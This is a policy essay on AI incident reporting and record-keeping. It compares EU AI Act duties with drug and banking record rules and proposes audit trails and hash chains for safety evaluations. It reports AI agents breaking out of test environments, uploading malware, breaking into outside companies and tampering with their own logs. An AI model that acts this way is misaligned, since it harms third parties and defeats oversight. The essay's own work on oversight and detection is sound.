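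Accounts differ on who received the requests. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a legal analysis in Chinese, describes all the requests as focused on systemic risk. But Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, reports that some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety and security, while more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Euractiv's account is probably the best, and it fits Mätzler's description of extra questions for providers whose models pose systemic risk. Virkkunen did not name the companies, but she said some providers had received nothing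 because the Commission had already been talking to them closely for months.

The safety questions covered several subjects:

- how providers protect their models and buildings, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model
- whether models run in environments that they cannot break out of, a point that Constantin takes from Virkkunen's later remarks to the scientific panel
- how much access outside evaluators get, and what providers do with safety recommendations from outsiders
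- how providers monitor the use of a model after its release

Most of these requests ask a company to describe its practices, which it can do if it has them. Mätzler still warns that the document, titled "Simple request for information", was harder to answer than its title suggests. The AI Office expected providers to have their documentation ready and to know whether their models counted as posing systemic risk.

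The copyright questions may have been harder for some developers to answer. Euractiv reports that the questions went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not replied to informal questions. A developer that has the information can still write the summary, but even a large fine cannot get a full list of sources from one that collected text from the internet for years without recording where it came from.

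The AI Office made tougher requests in the autumn, when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026), the two companies had to report every case in which a model breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result. The Commission also wanted information about reports that the newest models are harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

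The question about changes is easy, because each company knows what it has done since. Counting every breach means searching an enormous number of transcripts. Finding out whether the EU was affected depends partly on outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes one incident in which a model uploaded a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. At the end of July the company was still trying to reach one of the three organisations its models had broken into. There may not yet be a complete answer to why newer models are harder to monitor.

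### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

A provider might also argue that it does not have to answer because the incidents happened during internal tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews in October that the AI Act clearly does not apply to development and testing. He thought it a stretch to say that an agent had entered service because it escaped from a test.

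The EU AI Act could leave a dangerous prototype outside its rules for as long as the developer keeps it off the market. Huxiu's analysis points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Act also defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, and most of the duties are written for models that are already there.

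Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes a Commission official as saying, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official said the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison makes sense as policy but is weaker as law. The Act's research exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but this limit may not apply here, because the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and nobody intended to try these agents on Hugging Face. The Commission may have more success with models that were already on sale. The Decoder lists GPT-5.6 Sol among the models involved, alongside the unreleased prototype. If OpenAI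 had already released Sol in the EU, it could not easily describe Sol as pre-release research.

Whoever is right about the exemption, the AI Office should insist that a provider relying on it say so openly. The Office needs to respond differently to a provider that has no information than to one that thinks the Office has no right to ask, and a court can decide only whether the Office has that right.

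### "Why did the model do this?"

An examiner can learn from a loan file why a bank made a bad loan, because a person decided to make it and wrote down a reason. Nobody at Anthropic decided that a model should upload malware to a public software registry. Training sets the model's weights but produces no record of what the model will do in a situation nobody foresaw.

The transcript is the closest thing to an explanation. Anthropic had told the model, Claude Mythos 5, that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration made this untrue. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package would be a real attack if this were the real internet. It then dismissed this concern, partly because it did not recognise the certificates securing its connections and partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged.

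The model's written reasoning is essential evidence for an investigator, but it doesn't explain why training produced a model that interprets evidence in ways that favour convenient conclusions. Anthropic later called this pattern "biased reasoning", which describes the behaviour but doesn't explain it. A model's written reasoning may also omit things that influenced its action.

The paper *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sorts the possible causes of an incident into three types: the system itself, including its training data; the context, such as hostile instructions hidden in a web page; and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request. In the Mythos case, the false statement about internet access is clearly a contextual cause, and the misreading of the certificates looks like a cognitive error. Something in training may also have contributed, so all three types could have been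 involved. The transcript alone is not enough to determine how much each one mattered.

Guessing the cause from a model's behaviour can also go badly wrong. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes how Claude Opus 4.5, given search results containing fake defamatory content about Anthropic, made up different results. The model appeared to be lying to protect its maker, but closer inspection showed that it had taken the planted text for an attack and had been trained to ignore such attacks.

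METR set out how to answer these questions in its call for independent investigations, published on 28 July 2026. According to The Decoder's account, the researchers would need to:

- run every model involved, and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- read complete transcripts, or get access to the original test environments
- interview staff
- search the training data with an AI classifier, to count how often similar behaviour occurred during training
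- ideally, retrain a model without part of the data and see whether the behaviour disappears

In the Mythos case, the obvious first step would be to rerun the exercise with an accurate statement about internet access. If the model stopped uploading malware, the false statement was a large part of the cause. If it continued, the researchers would search its training for episodes in which it earned a reward by continuing despite similar warning signs.

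This looks like the right approach, though it is slow and expensive. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and retraining a large model even once costs a lot of money. The provider must also have kept the exact model version and the test environment. And models vary from run to run, so a clean rerun proves little. If a model misbehaves once in every 100 runs, there is about a 60% chance that 50 reruns will all be clean. The Barr rule should apply here too. A provider should not be able to use good runs to cancel out a bad one, and it should decide how many reruns to do before starting them.

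The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could do little of this because they could not query the main model. Earlier incidents from training were also out of scope, according to beSpacific's (2026) copy of their report. That exclusion matters a good deal if the cause lay in training. Huxiu reports that OpenAI staff saw unusual communication between agents in May and let training continue, which, according to safety experts, embedded the problem in the model's weights. Anthropic said in July that it was discussing a review in which METR could read all the transcripts and run the relevant models. Such a review would come much closer to the proposal, though Anthropic did not mention a search of the training data.

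### One request, worked through

Suppose the AI Office asks a provider for every run between 1 July and 30 September in which an agent reached a system outside its test environment.

Anthropic's experience suggests how hard it is for a firm to give a complete count of incidents. It began reviewing its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, in six out of 141,006 runs. In September it published the results of a much wider search. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that software flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, and that a fourth incident, from January, had come to light only in August. If a regulator had asked for a count on 30 July, Anthropic could have honestly given the wrong answer of three.

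The provider first has to decide what counts as a system the model "reached". One of Anthropic's models scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one company. That could count as reaching one system or thousands. The provider should state its definition and also give the figure under a broader one, so that the regulator can see how much the figure depends on the definition.

It then needs these records:

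- a list of every run in the period, including abandoned runs and those that outside testing firms carried out
- the settings of each test environment as someone actually built it, since all of Anthropic's incidents began with a connection that nobody knew was open
- network logs showing each connection out of the environment, stored where the agent cannot change them
- the transcripts
- the accounts and passwords that agents created or used
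- security alerts, with the name of whoever closed them and the reason
- complaints and warnings from outsiders

The network logs matter most because they don't depend on the agent's account of its actions. METR argued in October that developers should protect such monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure, because AI systems have started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

Few providers would have all of this for every run. The figures below are invented, but a truthful reply might look like this.

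| Runs | Surviving records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | Network logs and transcripts | 9 runs reached an outside system |
| 40,000 | Transcripts only | Software flagged 800 and staff read them all; 2 runs reached an outside system and 5 are unclear |
| 10,000 | None, because a testing firm deleted them | Unknown |

The provider can say that at least 11 runs reached an outside system. It should also estimate how many its software missed. Suppose staff read a random 1,000 of the 39,200 transcripts that the software did not flag, and found no incidents. If 0.3% of the 39,200 contained an incident, a sample of 1,000 would still include none of them about one time in 20. So the provider cannot confidently rule out as many as 118 more cases, and it can say nothing about the last 10,000 runs.

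The reply "We found 11 incidents" would be accurate but leave the regulator badly misinformed. The full reply is much more useful because the regulator can use it to decide where to look next. For instance, the cloud supplier may still have records of the testing firm's network traffic, and a second person should review the five unclear runs.

### What should follow "we cannot say"

When a provider says it cannot answer a request, the regulator should first ask for the reason in writing. A named senior person at the provider should state what staff searched, what is missing, who else might hold it and when a fuller answer will arrive. This discourages providers from saying they cannot answer before they have looked properly, and it gives the regulator specific claims to check. The provider should also have to preserve the relevant model versions, test environments and logs immediately, because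 an investigation months later will need them.

If the data exists but is scattered, the regulator should accept a partial answer by the deadline and set a date for the rest. A few months later, it should ask a similar question without warning, as bank supervisors do, to see whether the provider can answer faster. A provider that still can't answer faster should face a limit on growth, comparable to the limit on Citibank's acquisitions. It might, for example, need permission before running more agents without human approval.

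If nobody can find the cause of an incident, it should stay open in the provider's records and count in later decisions about the model, as the 89.5% result does in a batch record. The provider might still release the model if its own review and an outside one both suggest that the danger is small. After an attack on a real company, the regulator should be able to order an investigation of the kind METR describes and restrict the model's internet access until the investigation ends.

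When records are missing, the regulator should act quickly, as the Wirecard case showed, and go straight to anyone outside the provider who may hold a copy. It should treat the missing part as unknown, never as zero. When the law bars the provider from handing records over, the regulator should try options such as redaction, reading the records on site or, if the law is foreign, an agreement with that government. If these fail, the regulator should decide on the evidence it has, and it may reasonably assume that the missing records would not have helped the provider.

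A provider that expects punishment for admitting a gap will be tempted to fill it with a confident guess, which is worse because the regulator may believe it. An honest "we cannot say" should therefore always carry a lighter penalty than a false answer, which can bring a fine. But it should still have consequences, or keeping no logs would be the easiest policy. In the example, the provider should not be fined for admitting that a contractor deleted 10,000 runs, but it should have to stop testing with that contractor until the logs are in place.

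## Records made while the work is done

Many requests that firms cannot answer are for records that nobody made. Drug companies and stockbrokers have less room for such gaps than AI providers do, because the law specifies which records they must make and how long they must keep them. The drug rules are more detailed than the stockbroking rules. They rely on contemporaneous records, which a person or machine makes during the work, and on original records, which are the first capture of the data, whereas European AI law mostly requires summaries from model providers.

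### A batch of tablets, step by step

A drug company begins with a master record, roughly the recipe for a batch of a given size. *§ 211.186 Master production and control records* (from eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations) requires one person to sign the record and a second person to check it independently and sign it too.

For each batch, staff take a fresh copy of the master record and fill it in as they work. When they blend powder for tablets, for example, eCFR's *§ 211.188 Batch production and control records* requires the record to give the date, the blending machine used, the lot and weight of each ingredient, and the names of the person who did the step and the person who supervised or checked it. If a machine did the step automatically, the record names whoever checked the machine's work. The record also includes test results, details of any samples and specimens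 of the labels.

Staff must document each step "at the time of performance", as worded in FindLaw's copy of the rules, *§ 21.211.100 Written procedures; deviations*. They must also record and justify any departure from the procedure. A worker who fills in the form at the end of a shift relies on memory and may well write down what should have happened.

The batch record includes an arithmetic check. If the ingredients were enough for 1,000,000 tablets and the plant made 940,000, the yield is 94%. If the master record sets a minimum of 97%, the company has to find out what happened to the rest. A yield above the maximum also needs an explanation, because each tablet may contain too little of the drug. The company's quality staff review the whole record before they release the batch, and eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review* requires a written investigation of any discrepancy they cannot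 explain.

The laboratory rule, as reproduced on FindLaw, requires the laboratory to keep its own record with complete data from every test, including the source of the sample, the method, the calculations, and every graph and chart from the instruments. The person who did the test initials and dates the record. A second person then initials it to show that they have reviewed the original records, not just the final figure.

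Companies have to keep records of failed tests because a pass means little without them. If a faulty batch has a one-in-five chance of passing any single test, it has about a 67% chance of passing at least one of five.

The FDA's guidance document *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) sets out several ways to keep bad test results from being lost. Even when a company has a good scientific reason to invalidate a test, it keeps the result in the batch record along with the investigation. If an analyst reprocesses an instrument's output, the laboratory keeps every version. The instrument's software should save data after each sample injection rather than at the end of the set, so that a record remains if an analyst aborts the run halfway.

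A printout is often not a sufficient record. An analyst can reopen an electronic chromatogram and redraw its baseline, which makes a peak look larger or smaller. The printout shows only the version the analyst chose to print, and it may leave out the part of the trace where a contaminant would appear. For instruments whose data can be reprocessed in this way, the company has to keep the electronic file or a true copy.

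Drug companies must keep batch records for at least a year after the batch expires, or for three years after distribution for certain over-the-counter medicines that carry no expiry date, according to eCFR's *§ 211.180 General requirements*. The record of a tablet with a three-year shelf life therefore lasts about four years, so it should still exist if a patient falls ill after taking the last tablet in the bottle. At least once a year, companies must also use these records to review a representative number of batches of each product, including rejected ones, and see whether their methods need to change.

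### The ALCOA standard

Drug regulators use the term data integrity for records that are complete, consistent and accurate throughout their life. The FDA's guidance sums up what this takes in the acronym ALCOA:

- **Attributable:** the record shows who did the work. If ten analysts share one password, nobody can tell which of them deleted a file.
- **Legible:** someone else can read the record and make sense of it. The guidance gives the example of the number 23, which is meaningless without a unit such as milligrams.
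- **Contemporaneous:** the person or machine made the record during the work. Analysts may not write results on scrap paper, copy them into a notebook later and throw the paper away.
- **Original:** the company has the first capture of the data, or a copy that preserves everything in it.
- **Accurate:** the record matches what happened.

Under the FDA's procedure for its own laboratories, another competent analyst should be able to repeat the work from the written record alone. This is a good practical test, and few published AI evaluations would pass it, because they rarely give every setting and question.

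A record can meet the first four parts of the standard and still be false. For example, an analyst can sign, legibly and on time, for a weight they never measured. But inventing entries during the work is harder than rewriting a report afterwards, because each entry has to agree with the records that other people and machines are making at the same time.

### Audit trails for electronic records

Regulators require an audit trail for electronic records because, unlike a crossed-out entry on paper, an electronic change can leave no mark. The trail is an automatic, time-stamped history of who created, changed or deleted a record. The American rule dates from 1997 and is part of a set known as Part 11. eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems* requires the computer to generate the trail, forbids changes that obscure earlier entries, and makes the company keep the trail for as long as the record.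 If an analyst changes 89.5 to 98.5, the trail keeps both numbers, with the analyst's name and the time.

An audit trail, which records the changes made to a record, is useful only if someone reads it. The FDA's guidance says that whoever reviews a record should also review its audit trail, just as they would look at crossings-out on paper. Quality staff therefore need to check the audit trail before they release a batch.

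Companies resisted Part 11, and the FDA acknowledged complaints that some interpretations of it would raise costs and discourage new technology without much benefit to public health. According to FDA guidance on clinical trials, the agency announced in 2003 that it would interpret the rule narrowly and use discretion in enforcing several parts, including those on audit trails and record retention. Companies still had to keep complete original data under older rules. Gabriel Buta, writing on the blog of ISPE, an engineering society for the drug industry, calls the audit trail clause one of the least fully implemented requirements for computer systems under the rule. Many companies log who changed what and when, and assume that this is enough.

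The European Union's equivalent, the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), gives companies more discretion. They should consider, based on a risk assessment, whether a system needs an audit trail. McDowall (2014), in *Comparison of FDA and EU Regulations for Audit Trails*, found that the two sets of rules are similar in most respects, but that the American rules are worded explicitly while the European ones are open to interpretation.

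The Commission is now replacing Annex 11. According to *Drafts of EU GMP Guideline Annex 11, Annex 22 and Chapter 4* (2025), it published a draft on 7 July 2025 and took comments until 7 October. The draft would require companies to keep the audit trail switched on and locked so that no user could edit it. Paris (2026) reported in *European GMP Regulations*, from an industry conference, that the draft drew about 2,900 comments and that the drafting group was still working through them in April 2026. The inspectors' work plan sets a target of the last quarter of 2026 for the new version, according to GMP Publishing's *EMA*. The 2011 version applies until the new one takes effect.

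A rule that describes the log in technical detail may be out of date within a few years, while a vague one lets a company decide that it needs no log. An AI regulator would probably do better to specify what an outsider must be able to reconstruct, such as every change to a test score, and let the provider choose the software.

### Stockbrokers and the messages they did not keep

Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires American stockbrokers to keep most of their records for three or six years. They must keep messages about the firm's business for three years, and have them easily accessible for the first two.

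A broker that kept these records electronically used to need storage that nobody could overwrite or erase. In October 2022 the SEC added the option of using a system that allows changes, provided that a complete, time-stamped audit trail lets a reader re-create the original record and every later version.

Unalterable storage is simple to check, but it is awkward for records that legitimately change, such as a customer's address. Brokers often kept a second copy of everything just for the regulator. An audit trail avoids the need for a second copy, but the regulator then has to trust the software that writes the trail. Model providers could use unalterable storage for transcripts of finished runs, which never need to change, and an audit trail for scores, which may need correcting when someone finds a marking error.

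Firms began paying large penalties under the rule after bankers started discussing business on their own phones. In December 2021 JPMorgan's securities business agreed to pay the SEC $125 million. It admitted that from 2018 to 2020 its staff, including supervisors responsible for enforcing the rules, had discussed business by text, WhatsApp and personal email, and that it had kept none of these messages. In September 2022, 16 more firms agreed to pay the SEC a total of over $1.1 billion.

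Failing to keep the messages was the breach, so the SEC did not have to show that anyone had falsified a record or that the missing messages contained anything improper. The SEC could hardly have proved what was in messages that no longer existed, and if it had needed to, a firm with something to hide would have done best to lose them.

In 2024, two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, criticized the campaign and urged the agency to reconsider its approach. A firm with thousands of employees cannot stop every one of them from sending a text about work, so requiring near-perfect compliance punishes careful firms as well as careless ones. The duty to keep records also covered nearly anything staff wrote about the firm's business.

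A version for AI could be narrower, perhaps covering only messages in which staff decide whether a safety test counts, whether an incident needs to be reported or whether to release a model. A provider would be in breach if its engineers argued about a worrying result in a chat that deleted itself after a day, whatever they had said. The FDA already treats drug companies similarly. It considers an email that authorises the release of a batch to be a manufacturing record, which inspectors may read.

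### What AI law requires

The EU's AI Act has two sets of record-keeping duties, and the one that applies to model providers now is the weaker. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) quotes the Commission as saying that all providers of general-purpose models must document certain information and give it to authorities or to companies that build on the model. Article 53 and Annex XI require providers to keep up-to-date documentation of how they trained and tested the model, including its architecture, training data sources, computing power used and evaluation results. For models with systemic risk, providers must also describe their evaluation methods and any adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave.

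Annex XI requires only descriptions, so a provider could probably satisfy it with a well-written account of an evaluation whose transcripts it had deleted. This would be like a drug company keeping the summary table of its test results and throwing away the chromatograms behind it.

Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to keep their model documentation for ten years after a model's release and to protect it from unintended alteration. They also promise to keep information about serious incidents for at least five years. When they report to the AI Office on a model with systemic risk, they must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and supply more on request. A signatory that had deleted its transcripts could not supply more samples, so the code comes close to requiring original records, though it does not do so explicitly.

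The Act's second set of duties does require original records. Under Article 12, a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, must be able to log events automatically throughout its life. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for a suitable period of at least six months. These duties are not yet in force. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that on 29 June 2026 the EU's member states gave final approval to a delay. The rules for most high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, and those for systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices, on 2 August 2028.

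Even then, the logging duties may not cover the systems that have caused the most alarm. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones. A general-purpose agent that writes software might therefore fall outside Article 12. The article also covers systems in use and was not written for laboratory tests of a model.

The table sets these duties beside the drug and broker rules and the five-year term in the FRONTIER Act.

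| Rule | What the firm keeps | Originals or reports | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug rules | Batch records and all laboratory data | Originals | At least a year after the batch expires |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Business messages and trading records | Originals | Mostly three or six years |
| AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XI | A description of the model, its training and its test results | Reports | No period in the article |
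| EU code of practice | Model documentation and incident information | Mostly reports, with samples from evaluations | Ten years for documentation, five for incidents |
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 (postponed) | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | Originals | At least six months |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Assessment reports and supporting materials | Reports, with whatever originals the assessor relied on | Five years |

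### A batch record for one safety evaluation

A model provider could keep a batch record for each safety evaluation. In the invented example below, the provider tests whether a model will help someone make a nerve agent. Two entries include a fingerprint, a short code that software calculates from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file.

| Part of the record | Entry | Nearest drug equivalent |
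|---|---|---|
| Model | Version 4.2, with a fingerprint of its weights | Lot numbers of the ingredients |
| Test set | Version 3, 200 questions, with a fingerprint | Written test method |
| Settings | Instructions to the model, tools, length limit, and which safeguards were on | Instrument settings |
| Attempt 1 | Finished, with 12 dangerous answers out of 200 | First test |
| Attempt 2 | Abandoned after 50 questions, with 9 dangerous answers; an engineer gave a server fault as the reason | Aborted injection |
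| Attempt 3 | Finished under stricter instructions, with 5 dangerous answers out of 200 | Retest |
| Transcripts | All 450 questions and answers, in full | Chromatograms |
| Scoring | Another model, with its version, marked every answer; a named person rechecked 60 | Tester's initials |
| Later changes | A named person changed question 117 in attempt 3 from dangerous to safe; the old mark and the reason remain | Audit trail |
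| Review | Someone outside the testing team read the record and signed it | Second person's initials |

The model gave dangerous answers 6% of the time in attempt 1, 18% in the part of attempt 2 that ran, and 2% in attempt 3, where the correction left 4 bad answers out of 200. If the provider announced only the 2% rate, the figure would be accurate for attempt 3 but would omit the two higher rates. The record also shows that the provider made the instructions stricter before attempt 3. A regulator would want to know whether customers get the model with those instructions, and whether they can remove them.

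The first 50 questions in the abandoned attempt may have been the hardest, which would explain the 18%. Because the provider kept full transcripts, a reviewer can check the answers to the same 50 questions in attempt 1. If only 3 of those answers were dangerous, the difference needs an explanation, and the reviewer should ask for evidence of the server fault.

The fingerprint matters because staff can give two different files the same version number. A regulator that suspected a provider of testing one model and releasing another could compare the fingerprint of the tested model with that of the released one. It could have the second fingerprint calculated on the provider's own machines, so it would not need a copy of the weights.

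AI providers increasingly use one model to score another, so records need to identify who or what gave each score. When automatic equipment performs a step, the batch rule requires the name of the person who checked its work, and the same approach would suit scoring by models. The FDA's objection to shared passwords also applies to AI agents. If 50 agents work through one account, the log cannot show which one changed a score, so each agent needs its own identity.

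### How a hash chain exposes a change

An audit trail is a file, so someone with enough access could rewrite it. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. The software calculates a fingerprint for each entry from the entry's content and the previous entry's fingerprint, so a change to an early entry alters every fingerprint after it.

A toy version can be checked by hand. The calculation starts from 50. For each attempt, it multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the number of dangerous answers and keeps the last two digits. The last column shows the fingerprints that result if somebody later changes the 9 in attempt 2 to a 2, which would cut its failure rate from 18% to an unremarkable 4%.

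| Entry | Dangerous answers | True fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt 1 | 12 | 50 × 7 + 12 = 362, so **62** | **62** |
| Attempt 2 | 9, changed to 2 | 62 × 7 + 9 = 443, so **43** | 62 × 7 + 2 = 436, so **36** |
| Attempt 3 | 5 | 43 × 7 + 5 = 306, so **06** | 36 × 7 + 5 = 257, so **57** |

If the forger changes only the 9, anyone who repeats the calculation gets 36 where the log has 43. A more careful forger would also recalculate the later fingerprints, making the log look consistent. That forgery fails only if someone else already holds the true final fingerprint, 06, so the provider should send its latest fingerprint to the regulator or another outsider every day. A proper fingerprint reveals practically nothing about the entries behind it.

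A legitimate correction, like the one to question 117, goes in as a new entry at the end and leaves the old ones alone.

A two-digit fingerprint would be far too short in practice, because the forger could change the 5 in attempt 3 to 54 and get 06 again. Real systems compute the fingerprint from the full text of each entry, using a function such as SHA-256, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible fingerprints. Nobody has publicly shown how to make two different files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

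A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when it was written. If an engineer had recorded 2 dangerous answers in attempt 1 instead of 12, the first fingerprint would have been 52, the later ones would have been computed from it, and every check would have passed. The checks would also have passed if someone had run a fourth attempt and never logged it.

Providers can narrow this gap by having the program that runs the test, rather than a person, open a numbered entry before it asks the first question and fill it in as the answers arrive. Drug companies do something similar on paper, issuing blank forms in numbered sets and counting them back in so that a missing form stands out. An engineer could still abandon attempt 2, but could not easily remove the record of it, because the missing number would show.

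### Where to keep the log

The FDA recommends that the people who administer a computer system, and so can alter its files and settings, be independent of the people responsible for its records. The same reasoning applies to an AI provider's safety team. A team a week from a launch has a motive to alter a bad result, and even honest staff may persuade themselves that a failed run was a glitch. If they cannot edit the log, they have to argue in writing that the run was a glitch.

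Unlike a chromatograph in a drug laboratory, an AI agent may try to change the records of its own work. The agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to tamper with their logs. An agent may be able to find passwords, run commands and reach other machines, so if it gains control of the computer where it works, it could also change the logs stored there.

The log should be kept on a separate system that lets the test add entries but not change or delete them. A different group should run that system, and neither the tested model nor its team should have the passwords. The entries should come from software the agent cannot access, not from the agent's own summary of its work.

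This arrangement doesn't protect against cheating by the whole company, because the chief executive can give orders to both groups. The outside copy of the fingerprints helps detect later changes, but a company that controls the test software can still enter false results from the start.

### Privacy, storage and lawsuits

Privacy is the strongest objection to keeping more records. *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) observes that monitoring each query to a model affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and hackers and lawyers would seek access to a large archive of these conversations. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, because publishers suing the company wanted to search them for evidence. OpenAI objected that keeping the logs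 would break its promises to users.

Customer privacy is a good reason not to keep every conversation for years, but it applies much less to records of safety tests, because the provider or its contractors usually write the questions and no customer is involved. Some test transcripts still need strong protection because a test about nerve agents, for example, may produce a usable recipe.

Storing transcripts costs less than their number might suggest. Anthropic's search for incidents covered 481 million transcripts. If each held 400 kilobytes of text, about as much as a novel, they would take up roughly 192 terabytes. At two cents per gigabyte per month, a typical price for cloud storage, that would cost about $46,000 a year. Images, saved test environments and old copies of models would add a good deal more, but the staff who secure and search the archive would probably still cost more than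 the storage.

Companies also worry that detailed records will help people sue them. A transcript in which a model gives dangerous advice, followed by a message from an engineer who wants to launch anyway, would be powerful evidence. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that documentation lowers the legal risk for responsible developers by letting them prove they took care. They point out that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, which may be more than the industry's usual practice. In a 1932 case, the court found a tugboat owner at fault for having no working radio receiver, although most tugs lacked one too. By the same reasoning, an AI company could not defend poor records by showing that its rivals' were just as bad.

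Their argument is convincing for a careful company, but it relies on comparisons with aviation, nuclear power and other industries because few courts have yet decided such cases about AI. It doesn't apply to a careless company, which would be safer in court with fewer records. The best reason to make record-keeping compulsory is that companies with more to hide will keep fewer records if the law leaves the decision to their lawyers.

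Tiered retention, which means keeping different records for different lengths of time, would answer much of the privacy and storage problem. A reasonable version might look like this:

- The provider keeps the full records of safety evaluations and incidents for as long as anyone uses the model, plus five years. The FRONTIER Act contains the same period for the yearly compliance audit report.
- It keeps transcripts of its own agents' work for a year, then deletes most of them but holds on to the list of runs and their fingerprints.
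- It deletes ordinary customer conversations within weeks, apart from those that its safety software flags and a small random sample with names removed.
- It stops all relevant deletion as soon as it suspects an incident or a regulator tells it to.

The random sample would show roughly how many conversations the software had failed to flag. The one-year period for agents is a judgement, but six months looks too short, because a company that deleted its logs after six months might have had nothing left to examine by the time Anthropic's January incident came to light.

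## How false records are found

Good record-keeping rules make false entries harder to write, but a determined firm can still write them. Bank examiners and drug inspectors catch false records in five main ways. They check the firm's records against matching ones held by outsiders, ask whether the recorded work was physically possible, search computers for hidden or deleted work, look for results that are too alike, and listen to people inside the firm. Each method could work on a model provider, though some depend on records that providers do not yet have to keep.

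### The loans that belonged to another bank

The First National Bank of Keystone, a small bank in West Virginia, had assets of $107 million in 1992. It then began buying risky home loans from lenders around the country, bundling them into securities and selling those to investors. By 1999 it reported assets of $1.1 billion. Outside companies called servicers collected the borrowers' payments and passed the money to whoever owned the loans.

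OCC examiners criticised Keystone year after year, but its profits looked excellent. In the summer of 1999 they asked the servicers directly which loans belonged to the bank. Keystone's books included $515 million of loans it did not own, according to *Testimony of John D. Hawke, Jr* (Hawke, 2000), a statement to Congress by the head of the OCC. That was nearly half its reported assets, and the OCC closed the bank on 1 September.

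This method is called outside confirmation, and it suited Keystone's fraud because the borrowers and their loans were real. Keystone had bought many of the loans on behalf of another bank, United National, and then listed them as its own. An examiner could have read the whole file for one of these loans and found that the signature, house and payments were all genuine. The servicer's record of who owned the loan exposed the fraud.

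The Treasury's Office of Inspector General (OIG), a watchdog that reviews costly bank failures, thought there had been reason to check the loans sooner. Treasury OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2000) lists earlier verification of the loans among the steps that the warning signs may have justified. American Banker's *Treasury*, a news story about the OIG's full review, quotes the review as saying that verification seemed warranted "possibly as early as 1997". The OIG also accepted that stepping in earlier might not have reduced the loss much. Treasury OIG's *Safety, Soundness, and Accessibility of Financial Services* (2004) later put that loss at $651 million, and found that regulators had failed to verify information at three of the seven failed institutions the OIG had reviewed.

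According to *United States v. Church*, a 2001 decision by the Fourth Circuit appeals court, Keystone's chief operating officer, Terry Church, told staff to alter records and mislead the examiners. In August 1999 she had employees of the bank, her hardware store and her farm take bank records away and bury them. Federal investigators dug up records at the farm. A jury convicted Church and a colleague, Michael Graham, of obstructing the examination, and the appeals court upheld her conviction.

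Outside confirmation can still go wrong, as Keystone's auditor had shown a few months earlier. The OCC had made the bank hire a national accounting firm, and it chose Grant Thornton. The details come from *Grant Thornton v. Office of the Comptroller of the Currency* (Williams, 2008), the decision that overturned the OCC's fine on the firm. The auditor asked two servicers how much they held for Keystone:

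- Compu-Link confirmed $227 million, although the true figure was about $14 million. A judge at an earlier hearing suggested that Keystone's managers had got it to count United National's loans as well.
- Advanta replied in writing that it held $6.3 million, against $242 million on Keystone's books. When the auditor telephoned, a manager said that she had found another $236 million. Straight after the call she sent an email saying that this money belonged to United National.

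Grant Thornton, the auditor, relied on the phone call and gave the accounts a clean opinion in April 1999. After the OCC raised the alarm that summer, the firm compared the bank's reported income with the payments the servicers had sent and found the fraud in under an hour.

A regulator should ask an outsider what it holds without mentioning the firm's figure, and ask for the transactions behind any total. It should also find the outsider's address itself, because a firm that supplies the address can forge the reply, as someone forged Wirecard's bank letters.

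At a House hearing in February 2000, Representative John LaFalce asked whether examiners had come to focus so much on how banks manage risk that they neglected older ways of catching fraud (House Banking Committee, *Recent Bank Failures and Regulatory Initiatives*, 2000). The OCC was already building a database of verification procedures for examiners, but false records still get past them. Treasury OIG's *Failed Bank Limited Review Memorandum First National Bank of Lindsay* (2025) describes a bank where one or more employees altered records to hide weak loans from examiners. The estimated loss was 54% of the bank's assets.

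The cloud company that rents computers to a model provider is the closest equivalent to a loan servicer. It knows how many machines each account used and for how long. A regulator could ask it to list every large job between April and June, then compare the list with the provider's record of training runs and evaluations. Outside testing firms should have copies of their own results, and an organisation that an AI agent broke into may have logs of the intrusion.

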